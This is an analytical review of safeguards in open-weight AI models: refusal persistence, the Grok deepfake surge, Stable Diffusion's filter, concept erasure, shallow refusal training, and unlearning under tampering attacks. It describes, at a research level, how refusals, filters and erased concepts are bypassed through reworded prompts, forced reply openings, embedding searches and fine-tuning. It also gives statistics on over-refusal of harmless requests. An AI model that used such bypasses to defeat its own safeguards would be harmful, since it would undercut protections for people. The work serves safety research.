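Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped recommending outside help after the user's first "no" in at least half of their conversations. The median open-weight model kept recommending it through an average of 0.47 rejections, compared with 2.61 for the companies' flagship models, but the difference between types of model wasn't statistically significant. Two closed models had the lowest and highest averages, Claude Opus 5.5 at 0.01 and Gemini 3.7 Flash at 9.94.

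A chatbot can keep urging a user to get help without providing good care. Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the subject changed. The Claude models rarely repeated the referral but asked about safety in nearly every reply before the subject changed. Of all the replies that urged the user to get help, only 2% asked what was stopping them. Nepal and colleagues say it is unclear how persistent a chatbot should be. Because their user was scripted, the study can't show whether a real person would have called anyone.

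The wording of a refusal may matter as much as the decision to refuse. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that when a chatbot repeats the same refusal word for word in an emotionally sensitive conversation, the user either escalates or leaves, and the risk remains. The paper recommends acknowledging the user's point of view and offering a constructive next step. Developers have to train open-weight models to respond this way, because many of the apps that use the models won't add this behavior.

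### How often do people get past a refusal?

Nobody seems to have used public chat logs to measure how often ordinary users try to get round refusals. A researcher could find each refusal and check whether the user's next message rewords the request, argues or moves on. The count would miss users who switched to a different app, and people who know that others may read their chats could be more cautious than usual.

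The closest evidence comes from a trial with biology novices. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people difficult questions and computer-based tasks relevant to biological weapons risk. Some worked with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and others had only the internet. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Of the participants with access, 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty overcoming the models' safeguards, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that current safeguards barely reduce such use.

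That conclusion goes too far for casual users. The 89.6% counts participants who didn't mention a problem in their written answers, so it doesn't distinguish people whom no model refused from people who were refused and then persuaded the model to comply. The participants were also more like determined users than casual ones, because they had an assigned task, hours to spend on it and several models to switch between, and some had experience writing prompts.

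The trial does show that, for all users, a model won't refuse a dangerous question it doesn't recognise as dangerous, whether or not its filters have been removed. The answers may not help anyone in practice, though. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in a physical laboratory in which novices who used AI more didn't do better.

### What happened when Grok said yes

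Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is the clearest example of what people do when a popular service has a permissive default. In late December 2025, Musk announced that users of the social network X could have Grok edit any posted image with one click. On 31 December he shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Users then asked Grok to undress women and children in photographs, and in many cases it posted the results publicly.

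According to the New York Times' *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*, Grok generated 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, a fourteenfold increase. The newspaper conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of the later images were sexualised images of women. Even if all the earlier images had been too, the number of such images would have risen almost sixfold.

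Other estimates are higher. In *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), the Center for Countering Digital Hate randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made in 11 days. It classed 65% as sexualised, which implies about 3 million, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. Its definition included people in swimwear. The Center didn't examine the prompts, so it couldn't say how many of the people pictured had consented.

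xAI restricted the feature in two steps. On 9 January it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, although Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) notes that the separate Grok app remained free. About five days later X blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing, and TechSpot (2026) reports that this applied to subscribers as well. X also said it would block users from generating such images of real people in places where they are illegal, according to the German broadcaster DW.

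There seems to be no public count of images made after the restrictions, so nobody outside the company can say how far the volume fell. The restrictions didn't end the problem. In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that Wired had found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes still on Grok's website, while guides to getting round the limits circulated openly. By November, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026), two state attorneys general were suing several of Musk's companies.

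People could already make such images with other tools before Grok offered the feature, so the surge suggests that many who hadn't bothered with those tools joined in once it took a single click and everyone else seemed to be doing it. That supports the claim about defaults, but the figures are for images rather than people, and a few heavy users could account for many of them. Musk's publicity and the chance to humiliate someone publicly also contributed, and neither applies to a model run on a home computer.

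Grok is also a hosted service, so xAI could restrict the feature for every user at once, which the developer of an open-weight model can't do.

Determined users are harder to stop. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) tracked a 4chan board where people request sexual images. After the US TAKE IT DOWN Act passed, the board received on average about 3,300 more posts than its synthetic control, an estimate of how many it would have received without the Act. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts, 86.1% asked for fake sexual images of someone. Other members make the images, so the person asking has to know about the board but doesn't need any skill or a model.

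### Is knowing where to look the only obstacle left?

The best objection to the claim about defaults is that it is out of date. A single command can now download an uncensored model by name, so users only need to know that such models exist, which they can learn from one message. Michigan Public describes a cybercrime forum user who asked how to get past a model's guardrails to make scam calls. Another user recommended a tool that automatically removes refusals.

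Casual users still face other obstacles to switching to an uncensored model. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 of them meet a refusal, 20% know about uncensored models, half of those have a suitable computer or would pay for a service, and a quarter of the remainder care enough to switch. Then 25 people would switch (1,000 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.25). If everyone knew about uncensored models, 125 would switch, and the other 875 would still have only the refusal. Even 125 may be too high, because people who badly want such a model are more likely to have heard of one already.

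The objection is therefore strong for the fraudster and weaker for the pupil, who would have to leave the homework helper, find a computer and stay interested. It is weakest for someone in distress, who isn't trying to get around safeguards. That person could still end up using an uncensored model by choosing a companion or roleplay app that happens to run on one.

People who run models at home have described the remaining obstacles. For *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), Lee, Howison and colleagues studied r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum about running open models on your own hardware. They used software to sort 52,518 posts by topic, then closely read 134 posts and 2,270 comments. Even members of this unusually keen group complained of a "sharp learning curve", with scattered code and complicated installation, and one called it a "usability nightmare".

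The posts date from March 2023 to January 2025, before the automated tool appeared, and installation has become easier since. But the forum leaves out people who gave up before joining, so its members probably understate how much the difficulty deterred others. One small detail suggests that defaults matter even to hobbyists. When members listed what they wanted from a future version of Google's Gemma, some asked for less strict content filters, evidently preferring that to waiting for somebody to publish an uncensored copy.

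### Does over-refusal drive people away?

Over-refusal means declining harmless requests. If it pushes people towards uncensored models, a developer could weaken its own safeguards by making them too strict.

Some members of the forum that Lee and colleagues studied called the filters on commercial models "paternalistic" and compared a model limited for safety to a knife too dull to cut. They wanted to set their own standards and used uncensored models for things such as horror stories and erotic roleplay. Some defended the erotic roleplay as a safer alternative to conventional pornography. Members also had many other reasons for running models at home, including privacy, cost and the freedom to experiment. The study was qualitative, so it doesn't show how many people switched because of a refusal.

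Some people object to who sets the limits, rather than to the inconvenience. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the automated tool, told Michigan Public that a very small number of companies decide what is acceptable, which creates "a stifling intellectual climate". More accurate refusals might satisfy a novelist who just wants to write a convincing murder scene, but they wouldn't satisfy someone who objects to the companies making that decision at all.

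Harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones, so even a low rate of mistaken refusals affects many people. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model gets one request from each of a million people, and 1% of the requests are harmful. If it refuses 90% of the harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones, it makes 9,000 correct refusals and 19,800 mistaken ones. More than two-thirds of the people it refuses made harmless requests.

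If the developer then makes the model stricter, so that it refuses 95% of harmful requests and 4% of harmless ones, it will block 500 more harmful requests and 19,800 more harmless ones. If 25 in every 1,000 of the users whose harmless requests are newly refused switch to an uncensored model, as in the earlier example, 495 people will leave. Most of them will carry on writing horror stories, so their leaving doesn't cancel out the benefit of blocking 500 harmful requests. But all 495 will then have a model that refuses almost nothing, even if they later ask it for something harmful in anger or despair.

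It is unknown whether real switching rates come anywhere near that. To find out, researchers could compare models of similar size and quality that refuse harmless prompts at different rates. If over-refusal drives switching, the stricter models should have more downloads of uncensored copies for each download of the original. Researchers could then survey people who had recently installed an uncensored model, asking whether a refusal had prompted them and what they had been trying to do.

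## What happened with open-weight image generators?

Open-weight image generators have had removable safeguards since August 2022, when Stability AI publicly released Stable Diffusion, a model that turns written prompts into pictures. A graphics card with 6 gigabytes of memory was enough to run it at home. The first version came with an output filter. Developers have since moved their safeguards into the training data and then into the weights, and people have found ways around those too.

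### The safety checker of 2022

Stable Diffusion's first safeguard was a safety checker that examined the finished picture, because the model can't write a refusal as a language model can. Its developers hadn't documented how the checker worked, but Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked it out from the code.

The checker relied on CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts pictures and text into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers. A picture and a phrase that describes it get similar embeddings. The checker made an embedding of each new picture and compared it with 17 stored ones, each standing for a sensitive concept. The measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 if two embeddings point in exactly the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The checker blocked the picture if, for any concept i,

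similarity(picture, concept i) > threshold i

and the user then saw a black square.

Three more stored embeddings represented depictions of children. If a picture was too similar to one of these, the checker lowered all 17 thresholds by 0.01, according to the code reproduced in Boykis's *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*. With a threshold of 0.200, for example, a picture scoring 0.195 would normally pass, but the checker would block it if it also seemed to show a child.

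The developers had published embeddings of the checker's 17 concepts but not the words behind them. Rando and colleagues made embeddings of thousands of candidate words, looked for matches and recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly. All 17 were about nudity or sex, so the checker did not block violence or gore, even in pictures of children. It also did not block invented scenes showing real public figures.

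The checker was unreliable on nudity too. An embedding describes the whole picture, so explicit content could pass when it was only part of a busy scene. Images from one such prompt passed about half the time. The checker also sometimes blocked harmless pictures. Boykis got a black square after asking for dolphins. When Rando and colleagues asked for Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the checker blocked 8 of 15 attempts, but none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz or an unnamed man or woman.

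The developers told Rando and colleagues that they had hidden the words to spare users explicit content. The motive was reasonable, but hiding the words kept app builders from seeing that the checker ignored violence, so they didn't know to add their own filter.

The checker was also separate from the model, and the developers added it to the code only three days before the public release. The earlier release to researchers didn't include it. According to Boykis, people who ran Stable Diffusion through Diffusers, Hugging Face's software library for such models, got the checker automatically, while those who downloaded the weights to run themselves got no filter. A hobbyist could therefore avoid the checker without removing anything, by using a program that didn't include it. Boykis doesn't discuss AUTOMATIC1111's web interface or ComfyUI, two popular programs for running image models at home,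 so we can't tell from her account how many home users ever had the checker.

### Version 2 and the people who didn't switch

Rando and colleagues argued that removing sensitive pictures from the training data would probably work much better than any output filter. Stability AI tried this with Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. The company's founder, Emad Mostaque, explained the decision on Discord: "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model." (NSFW, "not safe for work", mostly means sexual material.) A model that has learned to draw both children and sexual material can combine them, so Stability AI removed the sexual material.

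This change meant training the model again from the start, which took 150,000 hours of graphics-processor time according to *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023). The paper also compares versions 1.4 and 2.0 on a standard set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 of version 1.4's pictures and 417 of version 2.0's, a fall of 48%.

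Many of those prompts don't mention nudity, so the test partly measures how often people get it without asking. Halving that rate is an improvement for casual users, and because the change is in the weights, it applies whichever program they run. It would matter less to someone who wants nudity and can keep generating pictures until one contains it.

The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* describes users' accusations of censorship and a group called Unstable Diffusion that planned to raise money for models without restrictions. Mostaque replied that anyone who wanted sexual content could fine-tune it back in, since adding material to a model is much easier than taking it out. In answering the critics, he also conceded that the filtering wouldn't stop a determined user.

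Besides the filtering, users disliked that asking for a particular artist's style no longer worked, and some assumed that Stability AI had removed the artists deliberately. Mostaque said the cause was a different version of CLIP, the component that interprets prompts, whose training data included fewer artists and celebrities. Gandikota and colleagues mention complaints that the filtering had lowered picture quality, but the filtering and the new CLIP were both large changes in the same release, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

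Many people kept using version 1.5, which predates the filtering. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that version 1.5 had more than 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face around January 2025, over two years after version 2 came out. Version 1.5 and the later Stable Diffusion XL were the two most popular Stable Diffusion models at that time, with 5 million monthly downloads between them, so XL must have had under 2 million and version 2 fewer still.

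These figures don't show that people stayed with version 1.5 because of nudity. Some may have preferred its pictures, and some were researchers, who still use it as a standard model for experiments. Downloads are also a rough measure of use.

A developer can't change what its older models will draw. Going by the detector test, the number of nude pictures might have fallen by about 48% if everyone had moved to version 2. If only 40% of users had moved, at the same rate whether or not they wanted nudity, it would have fallen by 19%. The true effect was probably smaller than either figure, because the people who wanted nudity had the most reason to keep using the older models. Language models that were never trained to refuse requests, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, pose the same problem.

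Safeguards in a new model therefore protect more people if the model is clearly better than the ones it replaces. The safeguards also shouldn't make the model worse at other things, because anyone who returns to an older model for better-drawn hands or a favourite art style loses them.

According to Stability AI's *Stable Safety*, the company still filters training data for the versions of Stable Diffusion that it develops alone, and it also filters prompts and outputs on its own hosted services.

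### Adding a face instead of removing a filter

Much of the misuse of image generators involves training a model on something new. To make convincing pictures of a particular woman, for example, someone has to train the model on photographs of her. Hawkins and colleagues studied the files this training produces. Most are LoRAs, small add-ons that adjust a model without changing its original weights. Making one takes as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a home computer with a powerful graphics card.

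On Civitai, a site for sharing image models, Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 model variants tagged "Celebrity", which people had downloaded 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. The tag wasn't limited to famous people. More than 1,000 of the variants also had a tag for Instagram, and at least one depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. In a separate sample from Civitai and Hugging Face, the researchers identified 2,083 deepfake variants by hand, and 96% of them depicted women.

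The number of these variants that people use for sexual pictures is harder to estimate. About 14.5% of the "Celebrity" variants had the tag "sexy", and well under 1% had "nude" or "nsfw". Civitai forbids sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders have good reason to leave such tags off. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues made no pictures with the models, and they could not see what other people made.

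Making a sexual deepfake requires a model that can draw both a particular person's face and nudity. Removing nudity from the training data takes away the second ability, which hinders someone who has only a face add-on. It doesn't stop someone who also finds an add-on for sexual content, and these are popular. Among the Stable Diffusion variants that Hawkins and colleagues examined on Hugging Face, those with openly sexual names received 9.3% of monthly downloads. The share falls to about 4% if the total includes the 5 million downloads of the two main base models. That is still probably higher than the share for uncensored language models, which was a few percent at most in 2025.

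Deepfake makers quickly adopted Flux, a family of image models that the German company Black Forest Labs first released in August 2024. Of the Flux variants in the sample, 29% were deepfakes, compared with 7.3% of the Stable Diffusion variants. On Civitai, the Flux deepfakes were downloaded about 722,000 times in five months, almost as many as the Stable Diffusion deepfakes' total of 759,000. The sample left out rarely downloaded models, so the percentages don't describe everything on the two sites. The figures still suggest that people who make deepfakes will change models for better pictures, even though many users of Stable Diffusion 1.5 didn't switch to version 2.

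Some offenders train models on records of real abuse. In *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), the Internet Watch Foundation reports finding 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. Its page *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* lists 3,443 videos for 2025 and 13 for 2024. If the total includes these videos, all of the growth came from video, and the number of still images fell from about 7,000 to about 4,600.

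The Foundation points to a significant expansion in open-source video models during 2025. It warns that its totals depend on where its analysts look, and the totals alone don't show which programs offenders used. But according to its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026), people can fine-tune models on photographs of real abuse. Someone who does this on a private computer already has the weights and the illegal pictures, so no filter or refusal the developer builds in will prevent it.

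### Teaching a model not to draw something

Because the 2022 checker was easy to switch off and retraining for version 2 was expensive, researchers looked for a cheaper safeguard built into the weights. They developed concept erasure, which trains a finished model to stop drawing something, such as nudity or one artist's style. Gandikota and colleagues presented their version as an answer to removable filters, writing that it "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights" and makes the weights safe to distribute.

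Their method uses the model's own knowledge of the concept. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes a little at each step by predicting which part of the current image is noise. The developer keeps one frozen copy of the model and trains another. At each training step, the frozen copy makes two predictions, one with no prompt (u) and one with a prompt naming the unwanted concept (c). The difference between them, c − u, is the direction in which the prompt pushes the picture. The second copy then learns to predict

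u − η(c − u)

when it gets that prompt, where η sets the strength of the push in the opposite direction. If one number in the prediction is 0.5 without the prompt and 0.8 with it, and η is 1, the new target is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. After 1,000 such steps, asking for the concept steers the picture away from it. The method needs no new pictures.

The developer can also choose which weights to train. Training only the weights that connect the prompt to the picture removes an artist's style when the prompt names the artist, and leaves other styles mostly unchanged. Nudity can appear even when the prompt doesn't ask for it, so Gandikota and colleagues trained the other weights instead, to keep the removal from depending on the prompt's wording.

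### Does the erased concept stay away?

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, used seven methods to erase ten kinds of object and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tried to bring them back. They first asked for the concept plainly, then used two kinds of automated search, one for wording that would produce the concept and one for an embedding that would do so directly. In the table, ESD-x and ESD-u are the two versions by Gandikota and colleagues. The first three columns of figures show how often a classifier recognised the erased concept, so lower is better. The last shows how often it recognised concepts that should have survived.

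| Method | Plain prompt | Searched wording | Searched embedding | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 26.8% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 21.0% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 16.6% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 7.2% | 58.2% | 71.7% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 10.3% | 6.2% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.7% | 6.3% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 52.2% |

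All seven methods work well against the plain requests most casual users would type. The third column is closer to an attack on an app by a determined user who has practiced on a private copy of the model. An ordinary text box doesn't accept an embedding, so the fourth column mainly concerns people who have the weights. Gandikota and colleagues said their method would withstand attacks by these people.

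The methods that best resisted both searches also did the most damage to the model's ability to draw unrelated things. Lu and colleagues think the gentler methods leave the concept in the model and steer its output away from it, while the harsher ones destroy more of the model's knowledge of the concept, along with some related knowledge. This trade-off could bring back the problem Stability AI had with version 2, because people have a reason to use an older model if the new one is worse at drawing unrelated things.

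Newer methods may have improved the balance. According to *AEGIS* (2026), earlier methods typically gained on one goal by losing on the other, whereas it and similar work aim at both. *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a method that let through 2.3% of adversarial rewordings, compared with 18.5% and 25.7% for two older methods. The developers ran that test themselves, and it covered only text.

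Fine-tuning more directly threatens the claim that erasure survives access to the weights. According to *M-ErasureBench* (2025), a benchmark for erasure methods, earlier research revived erased concepts by training the model on just a few samples. *Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur et al., 2024) found that this can also happen by accident, because fine-tuning on seemingly unrelated pictures could make Stable Diffusion relearn supposedly erased concepts.

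The largest test of such accidents gives a milder picture than its own summary suggests. Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, applied 11 safety methods to Stable Diffusion 1.5, fine-tuned each model on harmless pictures and measured how much more harmful its output became. They describe "frequent breakdowns" and a collapse of safety. Their robustness score is

1 / (1 + e^Δ)

where Δ is the rise in harmful output. A score of 0.5 therefore means no change, and anything higher means the model became safer. After they retrained all the weights on ordinary captioned photographs, four of the 11 models scored below 0.5 and seven scored above it. With captions in languages such as Arabic and Hindi, six had an average score below 0.5.

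The formula also gives the size of the changes, assuming a scale from 0 to 100 for harmful output. Alam and colleagues use that scale elsewhere in the paper, and their lowest scores would be impossible on a scale from 0 to 1. On the 0 to 100 scale, the worst result with ordinary photographs, 0.149, corresponds to a rise of about 1.7 percentage points, and the worst result on a set of adversarial prompts, 0.011, to a rise of about 4.5 points. Both rises are much smaller than the loss of refusals that Dombrowski and colleagues found in one language model after harmless fine-tuning.

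The two sets of tests also rank the methods differently. RECE was the most stable under harmless fine-tuning but failed against the embedding search 58% of the time. STEREO withstood that search well but became less safe after fine-tuning on ordinary photographs. The comparison is rough because the two teams erased different things from slightly different versions of the model. Still, a developer who had run only one kind of test could easily have picked a method that was weak against the other threat.

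*HOSE* (2026), a paper on another erasure method, describes filters and data cleaning as "surface-level patches". Some kinds of erasure seem to be surface-level patches too. But erasure, unlike a separate checker, stays with the model when someone runs it in a different program.

### Offensive words inside pictures

Newer image models can write legible text on signs and T-shirts, so they can also write insults and slurs. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, a paper by Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues for the 2026 AAAI conference on AI, tested whether existing safeguards catch this. Stable Diffusion's 2022 safety checker flagged between 27% and 46% of pictures with offensive text, depending on the model that made them. That is better than one might expect from a checker based on a list of sexual concepts, and Kumar and colleagues credit CLIP's ability to connect pictures with words.

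Reading the text with software and then checking it for offensive language worked better, catching 91% for Flux but only 50% for Stable Diffusion XL. Misspellings often made the software fail, though people could still read the words.

Home users can skip such checks, so Kumar and colleagues changed the weights instead. They made pairs of nearly identical pictures, one with an offensive word and one with a harmless substitute. They trained the model to produce the harmless picture from the offensive prompt, adjusting only the layers that draw text. In a user study, the share of offensive words that people recognised fell from 79% to 27%. For misspelled offensive words, which weren't in the training data, it fell from 76% to 11%.

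The share of harmless words that people could read also fell, from 83% to 55%. A café owner generating a picture of a menu board would notice that at once and might well go back to the unaltered model. Kumar and colleagues didn't report trying to undo the change by further fine-tuning, so it is unclear how long it would last if someone tried to remove it.

### What FLUX.2 ships with

FLUX.2, which Black Forest Labs began releasing in November 2025, combines most of these approaches. Its largest open-weight version, dev, has 32 billion parameters and can both generate images from text and edit uploaded photographs. The smaller klein versions have 4 billion to 9 billion parameters and are meant for home computers.

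According to Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), the company removed several kinds of nude and pornographic pictures from the training data and worked with the Internet Watch Foundation to remove known images of child abuse. It then fine-tuned the models over several rounds to suppress sexual pictures of real people and of children, including attempts to undress someone in an uploaded photograph. The dev version comes with input and output filters in the same repository, and its licence requires users to run them or review pictures by hand. The code also includes an example of invisible watermarking.

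Unlike the developers of the 2022 checker, Black Forest Labs had an outside firm, Cinder, test the models before release. Cinder used about 3,800 prompts, some direct and some disguised, and people judged the resulting pictures. The five FLUX.2 models produced less than a tenth as many violations as other popular open-weight models, including ones from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The extra fine-tuning had reduced violations by 77–98% from earlier versions of the same models. The klein models did best, which is useful because their home users are the least likely to keep a filter running.

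Black Forest Labs commissioned the tests and chose what to publish. The results are relative reductions, so they don't show how often an attack still works. If an early version had failed on 40% of the prompts, a 77% reduction would leave failures on about 9% and a 98% reduction on fewer than 1%. An app with thousands of users would need its own filter in the first case, and probably in the second. Black Forest Labs says ordinary moderation by the deployer can remove most or all of what remains. The tests covered only sexual pictures of real people and of children, so they don't show how the models handle violence or hateful text.

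People must log in and accept the licence before they can download the official copy of the dev version. Unsloth's *FLUX.2 [dev]* is an unmodified copy that anyone can download without doing so. The terms still apply, but Black Forest Labs can no longer see who has the model. Someone who downloads Unsloth's copy to edit holiday photographs still gets a model trained against making sexual deepfakes, even though they haven't accepted the licence.

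Cinder's evaluation did not directly measure how well the safeguards survive fine-tuning or LoRAs. Black Forest Labs expects FLUX.2 to be harder to modify than other models, because restoring what the company removed would take more skill, data and computing power. That is plausible for nudity, since the model's training data contained little of it. But most of the deepfake variants that Hawkins and colleagues counted were LoRAs, and the earlier Flux models were a popular base for them. An outside team could test the company's expectation by training LoRAs on ordinary portraits of consenting adults and rerunning Cinder's adult deepfake prompts.

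## Does resistance to prompts make a model harder to modify?

Black Forest Labs expects its safeguards to make FLUX.2 harder to modify. If the same were true of language models that firmly refuse harmful prompts, training a model to withstand jailbreaks would also protect it against people who hold the weights, and the weakest-link objection would be much less persuasive.

We can reasonably expect a model that resists prompts to be harder to modify if its training removed the knowledge behind an answer. A model that contains no information about nerve agents can't reveal any, however clever the prompt, and someone who fine-tunes it has to supply that information first. But if training only teaches the model to withhold the information, fine-tuning only has to reverse that behavior. Ordinary refusal training seems to work this second way, since the Llama 3 models that Dombrowski and colleagues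 tested still contained information about dangerous subjects after losing their refusals.

### Refusals that are a few words deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* why the habit of refusing is so easy to break. They gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, and about 96% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of the model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when they made its replies begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model had already learned from ordinary writing that a refusal usually follows an opening apology.

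Safety training can make a model look safe by changing only how its replies begin. When Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained and base versions of Llama and Gemma models, the two versions' predictions differed most over the first few tokens of a harmful reply and much less after that.

The weakness is easier to see if the chance of a harmful reply is split in two:

P(harmful reply) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful rest, given that opening)

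Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model starts to comply with 70% of harmful requests and finishes the harmful answer in 90% of those cases. It then gives a harmful reply to 63% of the requests. If safety training cuts the 70% to 1% and leaves the 90% alone, the model gives a harmful reply to only 0.9% of them. The model now looks very safe, but anything that makes it start complying as often as before brings the harmful replies back.

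A jailbreak can make a model answer harmful requests for one conversation, and fine-tuning can do so permanently. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful examples, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four, and 87.9% after six.

They also tried to make the refusals deeper by training the model on replies that start harmfully and then break off into a refusal. This training lowers the second number in the formula. The table shows how often the original and deepened models gave harmful answers in different tests.

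| Test | Original model | Deepened model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with specially optimised wording | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Many different sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Start of a harmful answer already supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| After fine-tuning on summarising text | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| After fine-tuning on writing database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% |
| After fine-tuning on harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |

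The deepened model did better in every test and was almost as helpful on ordinary requests. Only the first test used text that a person could type into any app. The improvement there was the smallest of the first three tests, though on a second set of prompts the rate fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. The deepened model kept nearly all of its refusals after harmless fine-tuning, but still complied more than half the time after harmful fine-tuning. The extra resistance to prompts therefore came with good protection against losing refusals by accident, but only a little against someone trying to remove them.

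Later work has extended refusals even further into the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a training method that, across three models, suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as a standard method did. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the suppression was still 2.7 times as strong as the standard method's. This helps when someone has already got the model past its first few words. But the model still has the knowledge, so there is no obvious reason the refusals should survive determined retraining.

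### Eight attempts to remove the knowledge

Unlearning is further training that aims to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. If it works, neither prompts nor tampering should recover that knowledge. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*.

The researchers used eight unlearning methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget biology that could be relevant to weapons. They saved eight versions from each method at different stages of training and added one that another group had released, for a total of 65 models. They then attacked each model in 11 ways. Five used only prompts, two interfered with the model's internal activations, and four changed its weights. They measured accuracy on a biology test with four options per question, so guessing scores about 0.25.

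The most successful method was representation rerouting, also known as circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful material. It cut the biology score from 0.70 to 0.26, roughly the level of guessing. The best prompt attack raised the score only to 0.28, recovering about 5% of the loss, while the best tampering attack raised it to 0.66, recovering about 91%. Someone who tested this model only with prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

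The table gives the best version from each method. The last column is the model's score for conversation quality, which was 0.78 before unlearning.

| Method | Biology score after unlearning | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| RMU + LAT | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
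| Representation noising | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

A model's resistance to prompts poorly predicts its score after tampering. In five of the table's eight rows, the best prompt attack raised the score by 0.02 or less, yet four of those five models scored 0.64 or more after tampering. RMU was weaker against prompts than representation rerouting but resisted tampering better. Fine-tuning never took more than 16 steps, and for six of the methods a single step raised the score by over 25 percentage points.

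Another of the study's results seems at first to suggest that resistance to prompts carries over to resistance to modification. Che and colleagues measured how well each of 11 attacks worked on each model, then used a standard statistical method to look for underlying patterns. Three patterns explained 89% of the variation. They would have explained much less if the attacks had exploited unrelated weaknesses, so a model's results on some attacks must help predict its results on others.

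But the strongest of the three patterns separates deliberate fine-tuning from all the other attacks. Prompts succeeded on the same models as milder kinds of tampering, such as interfering with activations, deleting less important weights and fine-tuning on harmless text. An unlearned model that resists prompts is therefore more likely to survive careless handling, but its resistance is much weaker evidence that it would survive deliberate retraining.

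A developer can still use deliberate fine-tuning to get a rough upper limit on what prompts will extract from a model, including prompts that nobody has invented yet. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. On 60 models, it did at least as well as prompt attacks that the UK's AI Security Institute had kept secret from most of the team.

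Che and colleagues ran similar tests on nine versions of Llama 3 8B, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply. Tampering worked on all eight safety-trained models, but its success did not clearly correlate with that of the prompt attacks. Che and colleagues attribute the lack of a clear correlation to having only nine models, so it is weak evidence that the two kinds of attack are unrelated. Tampering results did correlate well with those of a commercial attack that spreads its prompts over several turns. Because all nine models came from the same original, other model families may behave differently.

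### What training against tampering costs

Tampering largely undid every method in the table except TAR. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* introduced TAR in 2024 and described it as the first method to be robust in the paper's own tests. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes a copy of the model, then adjusts the original to make the attack less effective.

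In the tests by Che and colleagues, only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised TAR's biology score by more than ten percentage points. But TAR's conversation score was 0.12, and the model often struggled to write fluently. Che and colleagues combine the benefit and the cost in one score:

(fall in biology score − fall in general ability) / (original biology score − 0.25)

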